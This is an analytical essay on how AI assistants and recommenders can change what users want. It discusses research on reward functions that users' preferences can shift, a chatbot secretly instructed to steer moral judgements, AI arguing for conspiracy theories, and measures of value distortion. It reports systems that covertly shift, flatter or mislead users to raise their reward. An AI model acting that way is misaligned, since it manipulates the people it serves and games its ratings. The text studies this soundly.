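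Another difficulty is whether the aspirant must be grasping a real value. A loan shark's apprentice may admire his employer's ruthlessness, find himself too soft, and practise until he is ruthless too. If he counts as an aspirant, aspiring can end in a harmful preference. If he doesn't, because ruthlessness has no value for him to grasp, the account depends on a judgement about what is worth valuing and is no longer purely about process.

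### How much Helen's gladness proves

How strongly approval counts as evidence depends on how likely the person would have been to approve anyway. Suppose there is an even chance that a pension plan like Edna's is good for her. If people are glad of a good plan 95 per cent of the time and of a bad one 20 per cent of the time, her gladness raises the chance to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83 per cent.

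Now suppose that parents are glad 95 per cent of the time when parenthood was the better life for them, and 90 per cent of the time when it wasn't, because they love their children either way. Helen's gladness then raises an even chance only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent.

Regret would be much more informative. With the same figures, it would lower the chance to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or about 33 per cent. These numbers are also made up, but regret is more informative than approval wherever an experience tends to produce its own approval. This supports Sunstein's more modest claim that the test can rule out bad nudges even when it can't pick the best one. A government that sent thousands of these letters should look for recipients who wish it hadn't, although parents may be reluctant to admit this in front of their children.

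Helen's gladness has more authority over what should happen now. She wants to remain Sam's mother, and a friend who thinks the letter was an outrage has no reason to treat her wishes as less her own. She can also forgive the government for meddling, but she cannot consent at 45 to something it did when she was 35. If it had used emotional blackmail, her happiness with Sam would not excuse the officials who planned it.

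Her reasons for being glad also matter. Perhaps she felt for years before the letter that her life was too much about work, and raising Sam has changed that. She already held this standard before she raised him, so her approval is good evidence that she is better off in at least one respect. If all her reasons are about Sam himself, an old friend can believe them and still not know whether she would have been happier in Lisbon.

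## An AI assistant that can change what its user wants

The government wrote to Helen once, whereas an AI assistant may talk to its user every day for years and adjust its behaviour based on her responses. Developers usually want it to serve the user's preferences, which it has to infer from what she asks for, clicks on or rates highly. But its own behaviour can influence all of these. A system that scores well when its user is satisfied can raise its score by giving her more of what she wants, or by getting her to want things that are easier to provide.

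*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. It is already unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or her later instruction. Now suppose the assistant learned during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat vegetables. It soothes her, and she ends up eating badly, without guilt and perfectly content, which would have horrified her earlier self.

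### A model in which wants can change

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system chooses an action at each step, the world changes in response, and a reward function scores the step. The reward function represents what the user wants and normally stays the same. Carroll and colleagues use a five-part model in which the reward function can change, including as a result of the system's actions.

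| Symbol | Meaning | In the example of Bob, below |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the outside world | Only one, so it can be ignored |
| Θ | The possible states of mind of the user | Original Bob and converted Bob |
| *A* | The actions open to the system | Expose Bob to conspiracy theories, or do nothing |
| *T* | The probability of each next state of the world and of the user's mind, given the present ones and the action | Exposure produces converted Bob, and doing nothing produces original Bob |
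| *R* | A reward function for each state of mind | Two sets of scores |

Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because the usual methods of learning what people want from their behaviour can't separate the three. Someone who refuses breakfast because she has just eaten may therefore count as having a new θ, though nobody would say her values had changed.

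Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories and does not want the system to show him any. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each version of Bob has a view about both actions:

| | Do nothing | Expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Original Bob's score** | 10 | −100 |
| **Converted Bob's score** | −100 | 100 |

Each set of scores also covers what the system should do when Bob has the other set of preferences. Original Bob wants the system to leave him alone even if he has become a conspiracy theorist and is enjoying himself, while converted Bob wants the exposure to continue even if he has lost interest. No plan is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

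A natural rule is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, and add up the results. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward. Over *H* steps, numbered from 0, it is

*U* = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ), for *t* = 0 to *H* − 1,

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action and θₜ is Bob's state of mind. The number of steps the system takes into account, *H*, is its horizon.

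If the system always does nothing, original Bob gives each step 10, for a total of 10*H*. If it always exposes him, original Bob gives the first step −100 and converted Bob gives each later step 100, for a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100*H* − 200.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

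With three or more steps, the system scores highest by converting Bob immediately and keeping him converted. This requires no intent to deceive, since Bob's opinions are just another part of the world that affects its score.

Giving conversion a lower score would not protect original Bob if the system's horizon were long enough. If he scored it −1,000, the system would need a horizon of 13 steps rather than three, but it would still convert him. Original Bob could make his objection grow with the horizon, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end. Adding the scores also assumes that one Bob's 100 means as much as the other's, the same assumption that caused problems for Pettigrew's weighted selves.

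The system has an incentive to convert Bob because he is much easier to please afterwards. If converted Bob gave continued exposure a score of only 10, the total reward from exposing him would never catch up with the total from leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change. If the user's long-run average score is higher after the change than the best available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will bring the change about.

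Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but it can create other problems. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps serving clickbait, because clickbait gets a high score when a reader sees the headline, even though it makes her distrust the site later. A system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

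### The reluctant poet

The problem arose because the system used converted Bob's preferences to evaluate outcomes. One possible fix is to use only the preferences the user had at the start. This works for Bob, at least if he starts out as original Bob. The system never exposes him, because original Bob would always object.

An AI assistant that serves only its user's initial preferences works badly for Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He has done nothing about it, but the assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it. The assistant pushes him into poetry anyway and keeps him there. Each step of this life scores −10 by his new preferences, but the assistant ignores those scores, however long his misery lasts.

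One can have some sympathy for the assistant at first, because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and people are entitled to ambitions that make them somewhat less happy. But once he stops valuing poetry, he is suffering for an ambition he no longer has.

Relying on the initial preferences can also trap people. Suppose the developers learn Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The system will then keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, and if he happens to return to his earlier views, it will convert him again, because it still follows the preferences the developers first learned. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because as long as the system keeps him converted, he will ask it to continue.

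### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system. Five differ in whose preferences they use to score the result. Of the other three, one constrains how the user's preferences may develop, one looks only one step ahead, and one requires every possible self to agree. The last two columns give the objectives' results for an original Bob and an ambitious Derek.

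| Objective | What the system tries to achieve | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The highest total, with each step scored by the preferences the user has at that step | Expose him | Leave him alone |
| **Final reward** | The highest total by the preferences he has at the end | Expose him | Push him until the last step |
| **Initial reward** | The highest total by the preferences he had at the start | Leave him alone | Push him |
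| **Natural shifts reward** | The highest total by the preferences he would have had at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Push him |
| **Privileged reward** | The highest total by one set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The highest real-time total that leaves his preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
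| **Myopic reward** | The best next step by his present preferences | Leave him alone | Push him |
| **ParetoUD** | An efficient plan that every possible self considers at least as good as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The first five objectives answer the question of deference. Real-time reward gives the system an incentive to make users easy to please. Final reward is worse in this respect, because the system can ignore original Bob completely and will convert him even with a horizon of one step. In Derek's case, the system plans to push him into poetry and stop pushing at the last moment, presumably so that he has regained his ambition and no longer has to live as a poet when he does the scoring.

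Initial reward fails because it can lock in a person's initial preferences, and it also fails in cases like Derek's. Natural shifts reward avoids some of the lock-in because it lets a person's preferences develop as they would have without the assistant. But Derek would have remained ambitious without the assistant, so this objective also makes him a poet. It also doesn't reward the assistant for helping people develop better values than they would have reached on their own.

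Privileged reward is fine if the designer picks the right preferences, but picking them means siding with one of the two Bobs. Even a good choice can lead the system to move the user away from the privileged preferences. If the designer privileges the preferences of ambitious Derek, the system's success in satisfying them changes what he wants.

Constrained real-time reward is closer to a process account, because it rules out a whole class of influence however good the results. But it is very strict. An AI tutor under this rule could not give a bored pupil a love of chemistry, as a human teacher might, because the pupil's preferences would then develop differently than they would have without the tutor. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only plan the rule allows is to do nothing.

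Myopic reward removes the system's incentive to shape preferences for later reward, but the clickbait example shows that influencing a user can raise reward immediately. A system that ignores the future also can't help much with tasks that require planning. If Bob is already converted, the system will keep giving him conspiracy theories because he wants them now.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that the user must rate the plan at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. The plan must also be Pareto efficient, so no other plan that passes this test may score higher in one state of mind without scoring lower in another. The rule excludes exposure because original Bob rates it below inaction, and it excludes poetry because the unhappy poet rates that below inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that in real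 settings the rule would probably often recommend doing nothing.

ParetoUD does recommend action in one example, and I find that more worrying than its inaction. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. All his possible selves agree that two is better than one, so ParetoUD recommends frightening him. But Charlie rated his old life at −1, and he will rate the new one at −5, because he will be anxious and still missing his target. Priya's letter had the same defect, since both of her selves approved of a change that led to a life she rated lower. The unanimity rule also gives no weight to the fact that the assistant changed Charlie by scaring him.

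Current training methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, since people click according to what they want at that moment. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, which Carroll and colleagues liken to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot trained this way can score well by flattering its raters or hiding information from them. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons simplify how the systems work.

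### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, Diana rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energised and rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. She then also wants the trainer to nudge her on future evenings when she is tired and won't like it.

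This case has the same scores, actions and effects as Bob's, and only the names differ. Yet many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone. An objective that uses only the mathematical structure can't give both answers, because the structure is the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour, if there is one, may not be identifiable from that structure.

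Their argument requires only that the right answer could differ between two cases with the same numbers. They don't insist that nudging Diana is right, and she may have good reason to want a quiet evening.

Process theorists may feel vindicated by this, since the model leaves out much of what they care about. "Expose" and "nudge" are just labels. The numbers don't represent whether the trainer reminded Diana how well she slept after her last run or lied to her about her blood tests, or whether she installed the trainer because she wanted something to get her off the couch.

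But the model also leaves out how well people fare by any measure other than their own scores. Exercise is good for most people, and a conspiracy theorist may lose his friends and come to believe falsehoods. An outcome theorist with a list of objective goods can therefore distinguish Bob from Diana without considering how either changed. Since the two stories differ in both process and outcome, they can't show which of these the model is missing.

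A better test keeps Diana and her exercise the same and changes only the trainer's method. Suppose one trainer encourages her honestly, while another lies about her blood tests and she never finds out. She becomes equally fit and gives the same scores both times. The records of her preferences before and after would be identical, but a process theorist would condemn only the second trainer. So the record omits something that matters on a process account. The same argument works for outcomes if we keep the honest encouragement but replace exercise with roulette that ruins her financially. Only a theorist who thinks welfare consists entirely in getting what one prefers could be satisfied with the record.

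A designer could add the missing facts. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole sequence of events can be turned into an ordinary reward function if the model's states include the full history. A designer could therefore penalise lies if the history records them. Someone still has to decide that lies matter and identify them, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect every morally relevant fact in practice. Their model also gives Diana no direct way to say how she feels about being changed from one state of mind to another. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people score such changes.

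### Simulated users

Two years before the work on Bob and Derek, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem with simulated users. It compared a recommender that only maximised its reward with one penalised for shifting users' preferences, then scored the recommendations by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
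|---|---|---|
| Those users had while using the system | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The users whom the unpenalised system had changed preferred it, although it did much worse by their original standards. A company that measured only its current users' satisfaction would have chosen it. Companies might be reluctant to adopt the penalty because it reduced that satisfaction by nearly a third.

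These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company could only estimate. When the researchers scored the systems with estimated preferences, the unpenalised one got 1.28 instead of −0.08 by users' initial standards. The estimates made it look less harmful than it was, but still far worse than the penalised system, which got 5.57.

Simulated users change in whatever way the researchers have programmed, so the experiment demonstrates an incentive and a possible remedy, but not how easily real people change. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This is some evidence about real people, and experiments on people talking to chatbots provide more. Several of the eight objectives require an estimate of what people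 would have been like without a system, and the Facebook experiment shows that researchers can sometimes make one, at least for the average user.

### People who change their answers unprompted

People give inconsistent answers about what they value even when no one influences them. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants on ten occasions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. They found the answers unstable enough to raise concerns about AI tools that learn moral values from such choices, but each group had fewer than 50 people.

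Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three of the five planned sessions. In each session they judged 60 pairs of imaginary patients, who differed in eight respects, including how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they would gain, how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

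On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models matched less closely the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

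Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the midpoint of each measure. Of these, 147 had steadier answers and steadier models, and 153 were less steady on both. Another 49 had steadier answers but less steady models, and 55 had steadier models but less steady answers. These labels are relative, since splitting a group at its midpoint always puts about half of it on the unstable side.

Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an older language model, when it was trained on everyone's choices together. Predictions for the least steady group also tended to get worse over time.

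The researchers wanted to know which changes an AI system should follow. The two groups with steadier answers came to rely on fewer of the eight facts as the study went on. Someone who weighs every fact in the first session but only years of life gained in the fifth may have decided on reflection that nothing else matters, or she may have grown tired of reading the kidney cases. Her choices would be the same either way, but a system should use her later answers in the first case and her earlier ones in the second.

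Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't simply random, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult, when they used more of the facts, and when they took longer to decide. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks. If two patients seem almost equally deserving, a small random fluctuation can change the answer, so noise would also produce more changes on difficult pairs. Someone whose values never changed would count as 10 per cent unstable if they chose the same patient only nine times out of ten because the choice was close.

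The study lasted two weeks at most, and its participants were members of the public answering questions about imaginary patients. Many of the reversals were probably too brief to count as preference changes. But an assistant that learns from choices will mistake some of them for preference changes, and it may also dismiss a real change as noise.

This instability also makes influence harder to detect. If Diana's answers vary by 10 per cent from week to week, she is unlikely to notice that her trainer has moved them by 3 per cent. Across a million users, though, random changes mostly cancel out, and a consistent push of 3 per cent would be obvious in the average. The company that runs an assistant is therefore much better placed than any of its users to find out whether the assistant is changing them.

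Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This would often distinguish a tired participant from one who has made up her mind. It would help less with a user whose assistant has been influencing her, because she might readily explain her choice at length with reasons the assistant supplied.

### Testing Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences. On their proposal, a system should try to increase its user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy their five conditions. Put informally, these require the following:

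1. **Inner coherence.** The conflict between the user's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** Her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end, must stay below a limit.
3. **Bounded influence.** The gap between her expected preferences and those she would have had under some baseline must never exceed a maximum, δ, and the gaps at all the steps must add up to no more than a budget, *B*.
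4. **Epistemic integrity.** The system must not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should protect her future options.

They give formulas for the first four and describe the fifth in words.

The conditions work better together than any one of them alone. Converted Bob may be perfectly coherent, and he endorses what happened to him, so he meets the first two conditions. But he now believes false things, which violates epistemic integrity, while an honest nudge to Diana does not violate it. Kanwal and Tran can separate the two cases because they track beliefs apart from preferences, whereas Carroll and colleagues combine them in a single state of mind. Derek's assistant may never tell him anything untrue, but the miserable poet he becomes does not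 endorse the result, so the change fails the second condition.

Kanwal and Tran's opening example is harder for them to handle. YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Suppose she has no false beliefs about the band, loves being a fan and neglects nothing else she cares about. Only bounded influence could rule out this change, and whether it does depends on δ, *B* and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave all three open and say that setting them involves moral judgement as well as evidence.

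The formula for bounded influence is also flawed, because it is supposed to limit how quickly a system can change people but instead limits how far they can be from a baseline at any time. Suppose a user's political views are measured on a scale from −5 to 5, with a baseline of 0 and δ set at 1. The formula would allow the system to move her a full point overnight but forbid it to move her 1.1 points over ten years. To limit speed, it would have to compare her distance from the baseline at each step with her distance at the step before.

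The formula also fails to stop a system that is equally likely to push her 3 points left or 3 points right. Her *expected* position is still 0, so the measured gap is zero, even though she is certain to end up far from where she would have been. A better formula would measure how far she moves in each possible outcome and then average those distances.

Judging influence by whether it preserves a person's inner coherence can count against good influence. Elsa, whose cult taught her to love jazz, might begin to doubt the group and ask an assistant about its methods. Honest answers could put her loyalty in conflict with her other values for months, while soothing answers would keep her coherent. A limit on how much inner conflict an assistant may cause would have to be loose enough to allow such a crisis, and it would then also allow a manipulator to cause one.

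Bounded influence is meant to protect people against manipulation, but it measures only how much they change, not how. A friend who argues someone out of a lifelong prejudice changes her far more than an advertiser who plays on her insecurity to sell her shoes. Kanwal and Tran partly allow for this by letting the baseline vary, so that one might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor rather than with no tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. But choosing a baseline then involves judging which influences are good, and the condition was supposed to help with that judgement.

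None of the five conditions directly requires that the user agree to the influence or that it give her anything to weigh. An AI hypnotist that covertly gave Ruth a mild fondness for running could satisfy all of them. Alice's case suggests what a condition requiring agreement might add. She told her assistant how to treat her later requests but never agreed to let it talk her out of her worries, so soothing her to raise its own score would violate that condition even if she ended up delighted. The condition wouldn't settle what the assistant should do when she asks for fast food, because she may have changed her mind. The assistant could remind her of her earlier instruction and ask whether she still wants to be held to it.

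## Chatbots that change moral and factual views

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied real people, whereas Alice and her assistant are imaginary and the recommender experiment used simulated users. The researchers recruited 54 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, later excluding one because of incomplete data, and gave a chatbot secret instructions to shift the participants' moral judgements.

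### The Hong Kong experiment

Each participant read eight one-sentence scenarios. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. They then spoke aloud with a chatbot for five minutes, reading its replies, and rated the scenario again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight scenarios once more.

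For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and pushed for a different rating. It argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and it picked a direction at random if the rating was exactly 5. For the other four, a control chatbot made small talk, for example about whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. These are the average immorality ratings of the people who came back for the follow-up:

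| | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push towards strictness** | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| **Push towards leniency** | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| **Small talk** | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 people appear in the first row because the other 21 had rated none of the discussed scenarios below 5. Ratings immediately moved by more than a point when the shift was towards strictness and by half a point when it was towards leniency. On average, people stayed on the same side of the scale. Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further movement after the conversation was not statistically significant in either direction. Participants' views about punishment, which the chatbot was not instructed to change, shifted less consistently.

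The rule for choosing a direction makes these results harder to interpret. People's moral answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, so someone who gives an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one next time, even without any persuasion. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they would tend to move anyway. The steady average in the control condition doesn't rule this out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones offset each other.

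Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control scenarios into those participants first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Neither set changed significantly in the few minutes between the first and second ratings, while the ratings of the discussed scenarios did, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly and the low ones seemed to rise. The ratings of the discussed scenarios held steady, which the researchers take as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But by then the control ratings had moved in the same direction without any persuasion, so the chatbot's lasting effect may be smaller than the table suggests.

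Participants in the control condition made small talk instead of discussing the scenario, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's push from the effect of talking about a case for five minutes. Someone who rated the manager's favouritism at 2 might well move to 4 after discussing it with anybody.

Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that the attempt to influence them went largely unnoticed. This evidence is indirect, because a participant could notice that the chatbot was arguing for one side and still like it. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been more informative.

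### Relevant considerations, hidden aim

The chatbot was instructed to act as an empathetic ethics coach with a neutral position, ask for the participant's reasons, restate them fairly and then add its own considerations. To make someone stricter, it could bring up foreseeable harm or the duties that come with a role. To make someone more lenient, it could mention the pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of putting things right. It was also instructed never to reveal which way it was steering the participant.

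Most of this looks like rational persuasion. The considerations are relevant to the case, and a participant could weigh and reject each one. If responsiveness to reasons were the only test of a good process, the chatbot would have a fair chance of passing.

Suppose two participants, Mei and Kit, discuss the manager who promotes his relative. Mei rated his conduct 8 and Kit rated it 3. The chatbot talks to Mei about how hard it is to refuse one's family, and to Kit about the colleagues who deserved the job. Both arguments are sensible, but if Mei and Kit had swapped ratings, each would have heard the other's argument. Mei and Kit respond to reasons about the manager, but the chatbot chooses those reasons based on their ratings, and would choose them the same way if the manager had done something much worse.

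A barrister also argues for whichever side hires her, but the jury knows this and hears from the other side. Mei thinks she is talking to a neutral coach, so she has no reason to ask what the chatbot would have said if she had given a 3.

A chatbot can therefore persuade by argument and still hide its aim. If this one had begun by announcing that it would argue for leniency, it could have used the same words and Mei would have had much less to complain about. Ruth's hypnotist, when she books him herself, is the reverse case, since he is open about his aim but his method bypasses her judgement. The defence that the Hong Kong chatbot only offered arguments describes its method but leaves out the concealment.

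Good results don't settle the matter either. The chatbot made Mei more lenient and Kit stricter about the same manager. An outcome theorist who thinks the manager's conduct was moderately wrong could welcome both changes, since both ratings moved towards the middle. But the same instructions would have made the chatbot argue for leniency to someone who rated a murder at 9, so any improvement in people's judgement would have been luck.

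### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model had reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. The model then argued against the theory, responding to the reasons they gave. The reductions were unusually large (standardised effects of 0.79 and 1.15). Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had usually had modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers.

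The researchers had told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI system, so the aim was hidden here too. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later tested whether this mattered, changing one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. The effect persisted when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, made the AI's answers about half as long, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments substantially weakened the effect.

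These conversations seem to have worked mainly by giving people relevant evidence, with secrecy contributing little. On Colburn's test, an influence is covert only if the change depends on the person's not knowing about it. People who knew the AI's aim still changed their minds, so the original participants probably could have changed theirs even if they had known it. Misleading them about the AI's neutrality may still have been wrong, but the change in their beliefs doesn't seem to have depended on it. We don't yet know whether this is also true of the Hong Kong participants, because their experiment had no version in which the chatbot disclosed its aim.

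If people are following the evidence, it should be harder to talk them into a false theory than out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments.

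| | AI argues against the theory | AI argues for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o with its safeguards removed** | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| **Ordinary GPT-4o** | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| **Ordinary GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments** | −11.0 | +4.6 |

When the AI could lie, it raised belief in the theories on average about as much as it lowered it. Large shifts were more common when it argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, attempted to promote the theories in 97 per cent of conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused.

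Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it about as effective at debunking them. For beliefs, these results support the view that a good process matters as a sign of good results, since a rule that required honesty without specifying a conclusion favoured true conclusions. The advantage was incomplete, because about 6 per cent of the AI's claims in favour of the theories were still false, and a careful selection of truths can also mislead.

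The damage was also reversible. After conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another AI rebutted its false claims. In the first two experiments, belief in the theory then fell below its starting level.

### From beliefs to preferences

The belief that the moon landing was faked is not a preference, and a person can drop it without wanting anything different. The Hong Kong ratings are closer to preferences because they express what people value, but they may also reflect beliefs. The only information in the scenario is that a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. If Mei starts to imagine that the manager's family pressured him, she may rate him more leniently without caring any less about fairness. A change in her fundamental values would also show up in other cases, such as how she treats her own relatives, but the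 experiment did not measure that.

Some of the findings about beliefs also apply to preferences and moral views. Changing someone's beliefs often changes her derived preferences, as when a woman who becomes convinced that vaccines are a plot no longer wants to be vaccinated. A system that can argue well for either side of a factual question can probably do the same for a moral one, as the Hong Kong chatbot did.

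The remedies work less well for moral views. Requiring a chatbot to be accurate favours true beliefs because false ones need false support. But a chatbot can say accurate things both for and against judging the manager harshly. The Hong Kong chatbot already had instructions to rely on verifiable common sense, and requiring it to tell the truth would still have let it push Mei one way and Kit the other. Its influence would also be harder to correct. An experimenter could reveal the chatbot's aim and present the opposite case, but there might be no false statement to retract, and Mei might reasonably still find the point about family pressure convincing.

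### Moral verdicts on request

Experimenters chose these systems' aims. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use instead, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, an AI assistant, over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which develops Claude.

They count a person's value judgement as distorted if it is not authentic to their own values, meaning deep guiding principles rather than passing wants. In their example, a man is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort his beliefs by telling him that the forest is only scrubland. It could also leave his beliefs accurate but pressure him, without his realising it, to accept that economic needs should come before the environment.

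A transcript seldom reveals what a person's own values are, so the researchers measured the *potential* for distortion, which depends on how far the user hands moral judgement over to the AI. The potential is mild if she occasionally asks for the AI's opinion, and moderate if she regularly relies on it to decide what is right, for example by asking whether she is a good person. It is severe if she does this systematically and says things like "I only trust your ethical guidance". A Claude model rated the transcripts. On a test set, its rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient standard because the scale has only four levels.

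Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements. Moderate potential was more common, especially in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. In the moderate and severe value-judgement cases, users typically asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed the answer. Claude sometimes called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave.

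The researchers found no case in this sample where a value judgement had demonstrably been distorted. They could have detected one only if the user had recognised the distortion and said so in the same conversation, so finding none is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

Deferring to someone else's judgement can be an acceptable process. A woman whose husband reads all her messages, for example, may need someone to tell her plainly that this is controlling. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others can be harmless. Their measure identifies conversations where an AI's values could replace the user's, and some of those conversations may have helped the user.

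Their definition also has trouble if an assistant changes a person's values, because it compares her judgements with those values. Her later judgements would be authentic to her new values, just as Beth's devotion to philosophy matches the values her brainwashers gave her. To call those judgements distorted, one would have to judge them by the values she had before.

The measure might miss the Hong Kong chatbot for a different reason. Sharma and colleagues describe a conversation with no potential for distortion as one where the AI helps the user clarify her values and offers several perspectives. The Hong Kong chatbot had instructions to sound much like that. Someone who read Mei's conversation without seeing those instructions might think it was an example of good practice.

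### What a thumbs-up shows

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those with potential to distort beliefs or actions.

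The pattern changed when there were signs that distortion had occurred. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those with distorted value judgements or actions gave far fewer. The low ratings in the latter cases aren't surprising, because the researchers often identified them by the user's regret.

The experiments also suggest that people's opinion of a chatbot is a poor guide to how it affects them. Participants in Hong Kong liked the chatbot with the hidden aim about as much as the one that chatted about cats. In the first conspiracy experiment, people thought the AI that promoted false theories made better arguments and was more collaborative than the AI that debunked them. They also trusted AI more afterward. One likely reason is that they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them.

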